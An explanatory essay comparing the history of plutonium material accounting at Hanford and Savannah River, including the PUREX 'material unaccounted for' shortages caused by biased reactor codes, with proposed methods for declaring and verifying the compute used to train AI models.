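# Plutonium accounting at Hanford and the verification of AI training compute

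## What the two kinds of accounting count

In nuclear material accounting, operators record how much plutonium and uranium enters and leaves a site, calculate how much should remain, and measure what does remain. Inspectors check the result. Researchers have proposed a similar method, called compute accounting, for the computation used to train AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes it as verifying that declared uses explain a high fraction of the work a set of AI chips has done. Plutonium accountants have had about eighty years to learn how such records go wrong, and their experience with industrial quantities began at Hanford, in Washington State.

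### Uranium in, plutonium out

The US government acquired the Hanford site in March 1943 for the Manhattan Project. According to *A Short History of Hanford Waste Generation, Storage, and Release* (Gephart, 2003), Hanford's nine reactors and four separation plants produced nearly two-thirds of the plutonium used for US government purposes. *Plutonium Acquisitions*, a chapter in the Department of Energy's 1996 history *Plutonium*, puts Hanford's output at 67.4 tonnes, against 36.1 tonnes from the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The first reactor started up in September 1944 and the last shut down in January 1987. Hanford plutonium went into the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in July 1945, and into the Nagasaki bomb a month later.

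Plutonium barely exists in nature, so the project had to make it. A reactor, then called a "pile", slowly makes it from uranium. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* describes the steps. An atom of uranium-235, the rare kind that splits easily, breaks apart and releases heat and neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more uranium-235 and keep the chain reaction going. Others are absorbed by uranium-238, which makes up over 99% of natural uranium, and turn it into uranium-239. That atom decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239, the bomb material.

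The heat in a reactor and the neutrons that make plutonium come from the same fissions, so an accountant can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made from how much heat it has released. Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium* quotes a rule of thumb from the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak that a reactor makes about a gram of plutonium-239 for each megawatt of heat it sustains for a day. Hanford's first pile had a design output of 250 megawatts, which gives 250 grams a day, or 91 kilograms in a year without stoppages. Garwin and Charpak round this to a hundred kilograms. The rule is rough. Fuel in the middle of a tube is irradiated more heavily than fuel at the ends, so two pieces that went in on the same day can come out with different amounts of plutonium.

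The early reactors were fuelled with slugs, short uranium cylinders sealed in aluminium cans, which lay in rows in about 2,000 horizontal tubes. Operators pushed fresh slugs into the front of a tube, which forced irradiated ones out the back. From 1944 they kept records of both the fresh and the irradiated slugs. The plutonium was still inside the slugs at discharge, when about one uranium atom in 4,000 had changed, according to the Department of Energy's *T Plant, Chemical Separation Building*. The slugs stayed in storage for some weeks while the short-lived radioactivity died away, then went by rail to a separation plant, where operators dissolved them and extracted the plutonium chemically.

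The figure of one in 4,000 is from wartime. Over the whole life of the site, according to Gephart, the separation plants processed 96,900 tonnes of uranium and recovered about 67 tonnes of plutonium, or roughly one part in 1,450. Because the ratio varied, a count of slugs alone is a poor guide to the amount of plutonium. The accountant also needs to know how long each slug stayed in the reactor and at what power the reactor ran, and can't measure the plutonium directly until the separation plant has dissolved the material.

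### The material balance

The standard check on such a stock is a sum called the material balance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes to verify that states keep their safeguards commitments, defines its terms in a *Safeguards Glossary*. In slightly plainer words than the IAEA (2022) uses, the sum is:

**inventory difference = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − measured stock**

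The part in brackets is the book stock, the amount that should be there if the last measurement and every entry since were correct. The measured stock is the amount staff find when they take a physical inventory, batch by batch. Some batch figures are estimates derived from other measurements.

A hypothetical plant begins the year with 10 kg of plutonium. It receives 50 kg in irradiated fuel, ships 44 kg of product and sends 1 kg to waste. The book stock is 10 + 50 − 44 − 1, or 15 kg. Staff measure 14.6 kg, so the inventory difference is 0.4 kg. The same calculation works for a whole country, and the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) gives the figures for the United States.

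| | Invented plant, one year (kg) | United States, 1944–2009 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10 | none |
| Receipts | 50 | 111.7 |
| Removals | 45 | 14.0 |
| Book stock | 15 | 97.8, after adding 0.1 for classified transfers and rounding |
| Closing stock | 14.6 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 0.4 | 2.4 |

A positive difference means that the books show more plutonium than staff can find, and a negative one means that staff have found more than the books show. How much concern a difference warrants depends on the form of the material. Where a site handles plutonium as countable items, such as sealed fuel elements, the IAEA expects a difference of zero and regards anything else as a sign of a problem, perhaps a bookkeeping mistake. Where a site handles it in bulk, as powder or solution, the agency expects some difference, because every measurement carries an error. *Plutonium Removals*,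 another chapter of the 1996 history, cites a further source of difference, the plutonium that stays in a plant's equipment and is hard to measure. A Hanford slug was an item until the separation plant dissolved it, after which its contents were bulk material.

An inspector at a bulk plant therefore has to judge whether the difference is larger than measurement error would produce. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects this error to have a standard deviation of about 1%. For the 50 kg that passed through the invented plant, that is 0.5 kg, so a gap of 0.4 kg is unremarkable. If the plant had handled 800 kg, the standard deviation would be 8 kg.

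Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for unavoidable losses in manufacture and differs from a critical mass, which is the least that will sustain a chain reaction. Garwin and Charpak put the plutonium needed for a bomb at about six kilograms. A government could therefore hope to hide a bomb's worth of plutonium within the ordinary error of a large plant. The IAEA lists this method of concealment as "diversion into MUF".

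MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the term American accountants used until 1978 for what they now call the inventory difference. The IAEA still uses the old name. According to *Plutonium Removals*, MUF at various times also included routine operating losses and accidental losses, which accountants later recorded separately. An old MUF and a modern inventory difference for the same plant and year can therefore differ even though they describe the same plutonium. A large figure is not evidence of theft. The American figure is 2.4 tonnes, or 300 significant quantities, and the Department of Energy attributes a large part of it to waste that held more plutonium than the sites had recorded.

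### Counting operations

The AI models that concern compute accounting are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as text or other data passes through the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a measure of speed.) The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

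Nobody counts the operations one at a time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the machines:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because data takes time to move through memory and some calculations have to wait for others. Utilisation in language-model training is usually 20% to 60%. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers. The total is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20% utilisation, 3.5 × 10²⁵ at 40% and 5.2 × 10²⁵ at 60%. Someone who knew everything about this run except the utilisation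 would know the total only to within a factor of three. The peak speed also depends on the number format, since chips typically work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

The alternative starts from the model and its data:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Tokens are the pieces, often whole words or parts of words, that developers cut text into. The six in the formula is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run one token forward through the model and about four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by this formula, which implies nearly 16 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation, which allows for the length of the texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token,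 the formula counts only those parameters.

Llama also allows a rough check of one method against the other. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s. Those chips would need 27 days for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed, or 67 days at 40% utilisation. The longer figure is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual training time for a leading model.

The two estimates do not always agree so closely. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, they differed by a factor of about 1.4. An error of 40% would make a reprocessing plant's plutonium accounts useless. Erben and colleagues reply, in effect, that compute rules do not need the precision of plutonium accounting, because their thresholds are a factor of ten apart and mistaking 2 × 10²⁵ for 4 × 10²⁵ makes little difference. This is fair for a model well clear of a threshold, but for a model close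 to one, a factor of 1.4 can decide which side it falls on.

Another difference is that plutonium can be measured again later, while compute cannot. An inspector who doubts last year's plutonium figure can go back and weigh the metal again. A computing operation is over as soon as the chip has performed it, so there is no stock to measure and compare with the records. The nearest substitute is capacity, the most operations a known set of chips could have performed in that period.

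### Declaring a total

Declaring a total means stating it to an authority, for a particular model, and being answerable for its accuracy. The number means little without a rule for what it includes. For each move in its practice games, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search through possible continuations and only about 10¹¹ to learn from the result. For the same run, a developer who counted only the learning would declare a total several hundred times smaller than one who also counted the search.

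Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the model being trained. In general, they would include all computation that contributes directly to the finished model's parameters, and exclude abandoned experiments and the computation used to generate reusable training data with other models. They concede that excluding data generation is difficult to justify, because a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities and so should count.

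Even when the counting rule is settled, declared and measured compute can differ without any deception. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips, repeats included, performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures are correct, but the declared one counts only what the training required, while the higher one counts everything the hardware did. An inspector comparing them would find a third of the work unexplained, even though there was no hidden training run.

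Whoever receives a declaration of plutonium or FLOP needs to know whether it is correct, meaning that what it states is true, and whether it is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing it should contain. The IAEA began a programme in 1993 to strengthen its ability to verify both, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in states that had accepted its inspections. The material balance mainly tests correctness. A reactor missing from the accounts produces no inventory difference, however accurately the plutonium from other reactors is measured. Erben and colleagues likewise treat the verification of declared amounts separately from the search for undeclared training runs. A developer could declare one run accurately while conducting another on chips that no inspector knew about, and checking the declared figure would not reveal the second run.

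## 1944 to 1946: how Hanford tracked its fuel and plutonium

The Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation that ran the wartime project, compiled a history of its own work. The volume on Hanford's operations has a three-sentence paragraph headed "Plutonium Accountability". Card-indexing machines recorded the position, time under irradiation and power level for each of the roughly 70,000 slugs in a pile. The cards let operators pick out the tubes that held the most desirable amount of plutonium.

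Those cards were one link in a longer chain of records, which began with the uranium before it reached Washington State.

### Accounts kept by weight

DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford and ran it until September 1946, initially hired outside firms to turn cast uranium billets into rods. It had to account to the Army for all the metal, more than 1,500 tons. According to DuPont's *The Metal Fabrication Program* (1945), inspectors at each firm sent figures to Wilmington, Delaware, where a procurement group entered them in double-entry books that used weight instead of money. When the weights disagreed, because metal had oxidised or a scale was inaccurate, the group put the difference into a separate account, which served as an inventory difference. DuPont sent the Army a statement of the balance periodically and at the end of each order.

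Inaccurate scales caused much of the trouble. Billet suppliers and the firms receiving the billets often reported different weights, so the Army authorised better scales, and Revere Copper and Brass in Detroit bought two that read to one ounce. Scrap was harder to account for because turnings came back mixed with oxide and coolant. The uranium content was difficult to determine, so DuPont recorded only the source and type of the scrap and made no correction for purity. A pound of recorded scrap could therefore contain much less than a pound of uranium. When the work ended, staff cleaned out Revere's ventilation system to recover the dust, and at one site they collected the soil around a furnace that had burned uranium sludge.

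The rods that Revere sent to Hanford weighed almost the same when they arrived as when they left. Workers at Hanford machined them into slugs and sealed each slug in its own can. According to *The Plutonium Production Story at the Hanford Site* (Gerber 1996), they also stamped an identification number on the base of the can. They then held every slug in pressurised steam for about 40 hours to expose leaks, and fewer than one in 2,000 failed.

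DuPont filed daily and monthly reports on the uranium, and an Army office at the site, the Production Control Section, audited them. The reports had to cover scrap, sludge and cleaning solutions as well as slugs. The same office kept control accounts for uranium and polonium (a second product, which operators made by irradiating bismuth), but for plutonium the Manhattan District lists only an account of shipments. The slug cards and the separation plants' own records covered plutonium that had not yet left the site.

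### The slug cards

Operators started loading uranium into B Pile at 17:50 on 13 September 1944 and had filled 903 tubes by early on 19 September. Two of the tubes then lost too much water pressure, so operators emptied them, leaving 901 filled. They loaded D Pile faster, filling all 2,004 tubes with 35 slugs each between 5 and 10 December. That makes 70,140 slugs, which agrees with the round figure of 70,000. Gerber gives the usual load as 32 slugs to a tube, or about 64,000 to a pile.

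A count of days in the pile would not have been enough to tell these slugs apart, because plutonium output also depended on a slug's position and the pile's power level. The central tube made about twice as much plutonium as the average tube, and the outer tubes made less. Operators could even out production across the tubes by placing neutron-absorbing slugs near the middle. D Pile reached its rated power of 250 megawatts in February 1945, rose to 280 in June, returned to 250 in August, was down to 225 by the end of December and went back to 250 the following March. *Pile power level* (Smith, 1945) reported that staff had also met in the summer of 1945 to discuss going above 280.

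Managers needed to know the plutonium content of each tube to schedule the work. At first they timed discharges so that the plutonium content of the slugs reaching the separation plants would rise gradually. Later Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, stopped accepting plutonium from metal that contained more than 200 grams of it per tonne of uranium, because longer irradiation turned too much of the plutonium into plutonium-240, a heavier form that the laboratory did not want. Hanford had to reschedule its discharges and its deliveries of uranium billets to stay under the limit.

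DuPont had good reason to keep the cards accurate for that purpose, since an error could mean discharging the wrong tube. But nobody designed them to be hard to falsify or to convince a reader who doubted DuPont's word. Hanford did keep another set of records with a hostile reader in mind, the measurements of stray radiation from monitoring stations up to about fifty miles away. The history notes that the government could produce these readings as evidence if someone sued, but it makes no such remark about the slug cards. The same distinction will matter for training compute, because the records an engineer needs to run a job well may contain little that a suspicious inspector can test.

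### One week in August 1946

Technical staff also reported on the piles in a numbered series of weekly letters. The letter for 6 to 12 August 1946, Hanford Works' *100 Areas* (1946), takes its title from the site's name for the pile areas. The next one, also called *100 Areas*, covers 13 to 19 August. B Pile was on standby by then. The managers had shut it down in March because irradiation was making the graphite in all three piles swell, and they did not want all three to wear out together. The main entries for the other two were:

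| | D Pile | F Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Rated level | 50 megawatts below rated level |
| Shutdown | 19 hours on 13 August, routine | About 14 hours on 14 August, for maintenance |
| Discharged | 50 regular tubes and one corrosion tube | One corrosion tube |

A corrosion tube held slugs that staff had examined and measured with special care before charging, so they could later see how the cans had worn. The entries for these tubes are much more detailed. Tube 2382 had been in F Pile since 27 July 1945. Tube 2461, from D Pile, had accumulated 55 megawatt-days and contained six slightly blistered slugs, which staff identified by their position, counting from the upstream end. Staff also examined a tube taken out of B Pile on 8 August, after 298 days of operation and 147 days of downtime. It had accumulated 46 megawatt-days, compared with about 37 for an average tube over the same 298 days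 in a pile running at 250 megawatts.

The letter contains no plutonium figures, but someone who knew the piles' rated power could have estimated how much they had made. The Manhattan District put the yield at about 0.91 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, slightly below the one-gram rule of thumb. D Pile ran for 149 of the week's 168 hours. At 250 megawatts, that gives about 1,550 megawatt-days and 1.4 kilograms of plutonium. F Pile ran for 154 hours at 200 megawatts, which gives about 1.2 kilograms.

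The slugs in the fifty tubes from D Pile had built up their plutonium over earlier weeks or months, so a reader could not calculate the amount from the letter and needed the cards.

### From the basin to Los Alamos

Discharged slugs fell into a basin of water deep enough to shield the people working above it. Workers sorted the slugs with long tongs, put them into buckets that hung from an overhead rail, and weighed them. From the weight, workers could confirm how much metal had come out of the pile, but not how much of the uranium had become plutonium, because that change barely affects a slug's weight.

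The slugs stayed in their original buckets all the way to the separation plant, so staff could keep each discharge separate until the plant dissolved the slugs. After that, the accounts depended on samples of liquid. A batch began as roughly a ton of slugs and ended as about eight gallons of solution.

In February 1945, T Plant, the first separation plant to operate, had an overall yield of only 74.4%. Staff had measured losses of about 13%, which left roughly an eighth of the expected plutonium unexplained. The Manhattan District attributed the gap to difficulties analysing samples and to plutonium held up in the equipment. Both explanations are plausible for a new plant, whose pipes and vessels were filling for the first time. Still, the gap was far larger than the error of about 1% that the IAEA now expects in reprocessing. Part of the uncertainty lay in the starting figure, which came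 from a calculation.

DuPont handed the first finished plutonium to the Army's engineer at the site on 2 February 1945, and Los Alamos took custody of it three days later, about ten weeks after the first discharge from B Pile. At a conference in Chicago that April, Hanford agreed to send a history of each batch with the product. Each history gave the time and amount of irradiation, the concentration of plutonium in the discharged uranium, and the share of the batch that came from each pile discharge.

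Los Alamos also checked what it received, and its chemists found less plutonium than Hanford had reported shipping. In April 1946 chemists from the two sites met at Hanford and analysed identical samples, each group using its own methods and apparatus. Their results differed by no more than about 0.1%, so the methods of analysis did not explain the discrepancy. The chemists concluded that Los Alamos had not been dissolving the product completely and had been taking unrepresentative samples from it. After Los Alamos improved its technique, the figures agreed better, and both sites began to run duplicate analyses and carefully check the weights of the shipping cans.

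The strongest check in the chain was that two groups measured the same plutonium separately, and the group receiving it had a reason to complain if any was missing. But both groups worked for the same project under the same secrecy, and neither was trying to find out whether Hanford had made plutonium it never reported.

### What staff measured and what they calculated

| Entry | Where the figure came from | What staff could compare it with |
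|---|---|---|
| Uranium received | Weighing | The sender's weight |
| Slugs in a pile | A count at charging | The count and weight at discharge |
| Heat released | Power level and running time | Flow and warming of the cooling water |
| Plutonium in an irradiated slug | Calculation from power, time and position | Nothing direct until separation |
| Plutonium lost or held up in separation | Samples, and the gap between expected and recovered amounts | Later recovery, if any |
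| Plutonium shipped | Weighing and chemical analysis | Los Alamos's own analysis |

The check on heat was a good one because more than 90% of the heat passed directly from the uranium into the cooling water. About 30,000 gallons of water a minute flowed through each pile, and at 250 megawatts it warmed by about 32°C. If the power readings showed 250 megawatts but the water warmed by only 16°C, one of the instruments had to be wrong. Operators could also look for the fault tube by tube, because they could measure the inlet pressure and outlet water temperature of each of the 2,004 tubes.

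At first, staff could calculate plutonium from the heat produced only by using what the history calls the theoretical factors available at the time. The first discharge from B Pile, completed on 28 November 1944, contained 8.3 short tons of uranium that had received 216 megawatt-days of irradiation. With these factors, staff calculated that it held about 196 grams of plutonium, or 26 grams per tonne.

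Multiplying 216 by 0.91 also gives about 196 grams. This is slightly odd, because the Manhattan District defined the 0.91 grams as plutonium ready for delivery, after separation, whereas the 196 grams were still inside the slugs. The factor can't be exactly right for both, since T Plant at first recovered only three-quarters of the plutonium the slugs were supposed to contain. Operators could still rank tubes, because an error that applied equally to every tube would leave their order unchanged, but it would make any total wrong. Errors in calculated content troubled Hanford's accountants in later years, and reviewers who returned to the records in 1994 had to allow for them.

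Hanford took a physical inventory on 31 December 1946, just before the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. The inventory covered uranium, thorium and plutonium, but excluded material in the piles, storage basins, separation plants and waste tanks. It therefore did not test the calculations for plutonium that was forming, in storage, being processed or lost in waste. Staff could weigh fresh uranium and finished plutonium, but still relied on records for everything in between.

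### Who could see the figures

The operations volume was already secret, but its compilers still put the production figures in a separate "Top Secret" appendix. The appendix also held running totals of megawatt-days and of uranium discharged, the methods of delivery, and an estimate of how long the piles would last. An earlier volume on research by the Manhattan District (1944) had its production data in a similar appendix. According to the Department of Energy's introductory page, *Manhattan District History*, the Army made only a handful of copies of the history, and parts of about a third of its volumes are still classified.

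The weekly letters had more readers, though still not many. The letter for 13 to 19 August had a distribution list of 18 numbered copies. Several went to the Army's engineer at the site, including one for its patent group, and others went to named individuals and to files. The people on the list could follow the piles' operation closely without ever seeing a production total.

Suppliers knew much less. DuPont placed its orders for uranium work before it told the firms what the metal was, and correspondence called it names such as "Tuballoy" and "X-metal". The Army told the firms not to insure the metal, because an insurer would have had to know what it was covering. Revere processed the uranium only at weekends. Heavily armed military police drove the plutonium from Hanford to its destination without a stopover, until a special railway carriage replaced the convoy. After the bombings of August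 1945, the site's purpose was public knowledge, but the quantities remained secret.

A visitor without access to the figures could still have seen the pumping stations on the Columbia River and the power lines connecting the site to the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams. The power was largely used to drive the pumps. With all three piles running, 90,000 gallons of water a minute passed through them, more than a city of a million people would normally need. Anyone who learned this flow rate could have concluded that the site was getting rid of an enormous amount of heat.

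Estimating plutonium production from the water would have been much harder, because the flow did not rise and fall with the power. In the August letter, staff reported flows in F Pile's four supply pipes that add up to about 31,400 gallons a minute. That is slightly more than the standard 30,000, although the pile was running at 200 megawatts instead of 250. The lower power would have shown up in the water's temperature, which rose by about 24°C instead of the 32°C expected at full power. But the water then stood in a basin for half an hour to six hours, according to Gerber, and would have lost some of its heat before it returned to the river. In summer the operators of D and F also chilled part of the supply before it entered the piles. The pumps would have kept running after a shutdown, because the slugs continued to give off heat.

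The separation plants also left traces. When workers dissolved the slugs, radioactive gases escaped through tall stacks, and by December 1945 Hanford's staff had found radioactive iodine in sagebrush tens of miles from the site. An outsider with the right instruments could have found it too, and inferred that someone was dissolving recently irradiated uranium. But the amount of iodine would have been a poor guide to the amount of plutonium, because it also depended on how long the slugs were stored before separation. That same December, Hanford decided to extend storage from 35 days to 60. In the extra time, iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, would have decayed to about a ninth of its earlier level, while the amount of plutonium in the slugs stayed practically the same.

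## 1947 to 1992: why the plutonium books did not balance

In January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission took over three reactors at Hanford. By the end of 1963 it had added six more, and engineers had raised the power of the old ones far above their design levels. B Reactor, designed for 250 megawatts, reached 2,210 by the early 1960s. Figures in *Plutonium Acquisitions* show that the eight oldest reactors could by then run at more than 21,000 megawatts together, nearly thirty times the site's capacity in 1945.

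From 1955 Hanford's main separation plant was PUREX (plutonium uranium extraction). By the end of 1992 the plant's recorded shortages added up to more than 400 kg of plutonium, or fifty significant quantities.

The shortage attracted outside attention because of concerns about safety rather than theft. In August 1993, officials were discussing how to close PUREX permanently. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, asked whether the missing plutonium might still be inside. Enough of it in one place could start an accidental chain reaction, and workers were about to take the equipment apart. Timothy Dwyer, the Board's programme manager for Hanford, went to the plant that November to look at the records. *Report on Review of Plutonium Uranium Extraction (PUREX) Facility Material Unaccounted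 For* (Dwyer, 1994) explains how the plant's accountants calculated their figures and where each could be wrong.

### The sum at PUREX

The formula, which Dwyer calls "deceptively simple", was:

**MUF = calculated input − output − waste − change in vessel stock**

This is the ordinary material balance with the terms in a different order.

Staff had the most accurate figures for the output. It went to the Plutonium Finishing Plant, another Hanford facility, as a fairly pure product, and staff sampled and analysed it several times under tight controls.

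They knew much less about the waste. They typically took one sample from each transfer, assumed the liquid was evenly mixed, and had trouble analysing it because of its chemistry. This had a limited effect because very little of the plutonium ended up in the waste. If 1% of a plant's plutonium goes to waste and the measurement is wrong by 20%, the error is only 0.2% of the plant's total.

The amount of plutonium in the vessels changed constantly while the plant was running. At the end of a campaign (a continuous period of processing), operators flushed the system until the liquid coming out contained less than 0.01% plutonium, then refilled it with clean chemicals. This removed most of the uncertainty, but plutonium could remain in pipes, in residues at the bottom of vessels, and in sumps and catch basins outside the normal route.

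The input caused most of the trouble, because for the plant's first 17 years nobody entered a measured figure for it.

### A prediction in place of a measurement

Until the early 1970s, the accountants took their input from reactor codes, computer calculations that predicted how much plutonium the fuel should contain. The slug cards of 1944 had relied on the same kind of calculation. Hanford's physicists issued instructions for particular loads of fuel. For example, the two-page *Accountability equations for plutonium and tritium yields for PT-IP-305-C at 105-H* (Nechodom, May 1961) recommends values for predicting the build-up in certain test loads at H Reactor.

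Any error in the prediction appeared in full in the MUF. Suppose a code predicts that a year's fuel contains 1,000 kg of plutonium, but it actually contains 970 kg. The plant ships 960 kg, sends 8 kg to waste and ends the year with 2 kg more in its vessels than it started with. No plutonium is missing, but the formula gives 1,000 − 960 − 8 − 2, a shortage of 30 kg. The code's prediction plays the same role here as an assumed utilisation figure does in an estimate of training compute.

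Several independent methods showed that Hanford's codes consistently predicted too much plutonium. A small bias was enough to create a gap of four hundred kilograms, which is about 0.6% of the 67.4 tonnes that Hanford made in its lifetime. The gap is a larger share of what passed through PUREX, which opened eleven years after the first reactor.

Hanford tried to correct the codes. In 1959 PUREX staff developed the plutonium ratio method, a new way of sampling and analysing fuel at the head of the plant. After two years of results, Hanford lowered the codes' predictions in July 1961. Better sampling and further comparisons led it to lower them again in June 1965.

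Over the next seven years Hanford gradually increased the exposure of its fuel, the amount of irradiation each piece received before discharge. The codes were apparently very sensitive to this, and the new errors overwhelmed both corrections. Dwyer does not give the physics, but a likely reason is that some of the plutonium in heavily irradiated fuel itself fissions, so a calculation that fits lightly irradiated fuel predicts too much plutonium. The corrections were based on measurements of older fuel and were reliable only for fuel similar to it.

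PUREX went on standby in 1972 and restarted in 1983. This time staff calculated the input from samples of dissolved fuel in the feed tank. The sampling equipment had biases of its own, which nobody corrected, but the yearly differences were generally about a tenth of their former size.

That drop is good evidence that most of the earlier losses had occurred only on paper, though Dwyer compares yearly differences without adjusting for throughput. Eight of Hanford's nine reactors had closed by January 1971, so PUREX probably handled less plutonium per year in the 1980s, which alone would have made the differences smaller. The case against the codes doesn't depend on this comparison, however, because the independent analyses had already found the bias while the old system was in use.

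The accountants never adjusted the books for a campaign or a year after closing them. The 1961 correction changed later inputs but not the recorded losses of 1955 to 1961, and the 1965 correction likewise left the recorded losses of earlier years unchanged. The total of over 400 kg therefore combines figures that staff calculated in at least four ways: with the original codes, with each of two revisions, and from samples. Plant managers assumed that the true figure was well below the published one. They were probably right, but no one can tell from the total how much lower it was.

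### The search of 1969

In 1969 PUREX recorded a difference of more than 40 kg. Staff flushed and inspected all the vessels, sumps and catch basins, but recovered less than a tenth of the missing amount. About two-thirds of what they recovered came from the process line, and the rest came from washing down equipment and draining sumps.

Concern about a build-up also led staff to make visual inspections that year. They put a video camera into a tank called the "bathtub", whose shape made it the most likely place for plutonium to collect, and saw almost none. They also photographed the air tunnel and checked some of the ductwork for plutonium. The only appreciable amount they found was about 500 grams in sludge from one of the process cells.

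A search like this can rule out the places searched, but it can't show whether the plutonium went out with the waste, was stolen or never existed. For PUREX, the most convincing explanation is that it never existed, because there is evidence that the codes were overstating the input.

Elsewhere at Hanford, missing plutonium did turn up in the equipment. The Department of Energy's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1978) records a gain of 35.9 kg there in the middle of 1977. Staff had used newly developed gamma and neutron instruments to measure plutonium held up in more than 40 glove boxes, sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium through fitted gloves. Ordinary sampling would have required dismantling the boxes. The gain was more than four significant quantities of plutonium that had already been in the boxes, but the inventory had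 contained no measurement of it.

PUREX's last entries also suggest the plant was not as empty as its managers believed. Operators shut it down mid-campaign in 1988 and did a cleanout run in 1990. They flushed the solution vessels and glove boxes, and the final samples showed little or no plutonium left. They did not flush the sump jets or the vessel ventilation system, and they cleaned one section, the N-cell package, only later and without liquid. The accounts then showed a difference of minus 4.35 kg for 1991 and minus 3.36 kg for 1992.

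On paper, PUREX had gained 7.71 kg of plutonium in two years, just under a significant quantity. The plant was no longer dissolving fuel, so it couldn't have made plutonium or received it from a reactor. Either some had been sitting in PUREX unrecorded or the measurements were wrong. Dwyer left the question open for the Board's staff to investigate. The managers apparently came to believe that an accidental chain reaction was no longer a danger. According to the Westinghouse Hanford Company's *PUREX/UO3 Facilities Deactivation Lessons Learned History* (1996), the plant's criticality alarm, which warned of such a reaction, went out of service permanently in June 1996.

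### The same fault at Savannah River

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, found much the same problem at the country's other plutonium production site. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding* (1980) reports a net shortage of 145.5 kg at the Savannah River reprocessing plant for fiscal years 1955 to 1978. The Department of Energy attributed 98.3 kg to the difference between the calculated input and what staff measured after dissolving the fuel, and 89.2 kg to imprecise measuring instruments. Various accounting corrections reduced the total by 42 kg.

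The 98.3 kg is small only because larger errors partly cancelled. From 1955 to 1967 the plant measured 138 kg more plutonium than the calculations predicted, and from 1968 to 1978 it measured 237 kg less. Staff kept adjusting the equation to fit experience:

| Date | What staff found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1955 | Calculated production was 8–10% above the amount recovered | Staff changed the equation |
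| November 1963 | The equation was 3–5% too high | Staff changed it again |
| April 1967 | The plant was recovering 4% more than calculated | Staff changed it a third time |
| 1968 | | The Atomic Energy Commission changed the enrichment of the fuel, and large shortages followed |

GAO calls this trial and error. The sequence resembles Hanford's in that staff fitted the equation to the fuel they had been processing, and then the fuel changed.

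The Commission's local managers eventually asked headquarters to take the code errors out of MUF. They argued that the term wrongly suggested missing material, and that the change would halve the recorded figure and "aid in gaining public and governmental acceptance of the nuclear industry". In November 1977 the contractor was told to make the change and reduce the existing balance by 37.7 kg.

It made technical sense to begin a plant's balance with a measurement rather than a prediction, at the first tank where someone could take a sample. But the change also removed the only check on how much plutonium was in fuel that had left the reactor and not yet reached the tank. For that stage the Department relied on counting the fuel rods, which could not show how much plutonium they contained.

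### One per cent of five tonnes

Replacing the codes with samples removed the worst error at PUREX but left the error in the samples. How much that error matters depends on how much plutonium a plant handles.

*Improved Material Accounting for Plutonium Processing Facilities* (McSween, Johnston and colleagues, 1975) worked out what good accounting could achieve at a commercial separation plant of the kind that industry expected to be running in the mid-1980s. The study, written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, used a measure called the "limit of error", which is twice the standard deviation of the MUF. If no plutonium is missing, the MUF should fall within this limit about 95 times in 100. The limit was 54.4 kg for a plant taking in 7,568 kg of plutonium over six months and using the best measurements then available.

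The table compares that plant with Hanford. The first row assumes that the three wartime piles ran continuously at 250 megawatts all year. The second uses Hanford's peak production, 5.3 tonnes in 1965.

| | Plutonium (kg) | Error (%) | Error (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wartime piles, one year | 250 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Hanford in 1965 | 5,300 | 1 | 53 | 6.6 |
| Modelled plant, six months | 7,568 | 0.72 | 54.4 | 6.8 |

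With a measurement error of 1%, an accountant could have noticed the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium in 1945 but could have missed the loss of six bombs' worth in 1965. To bring the error below 8 kg at Hanford's peak, staff would have had to measure the plutonium to within 0.15%. At Savannah River in the late 1970s, measurements of plutonium concentration in the input tank were uncertain by 2% to 5%, and the site was buying instruments that it expected to reduce this to 0.2%. Even a 0.2% error would have come to 10.6 kg on Hanford's 1965 output if it all ran in one direction.

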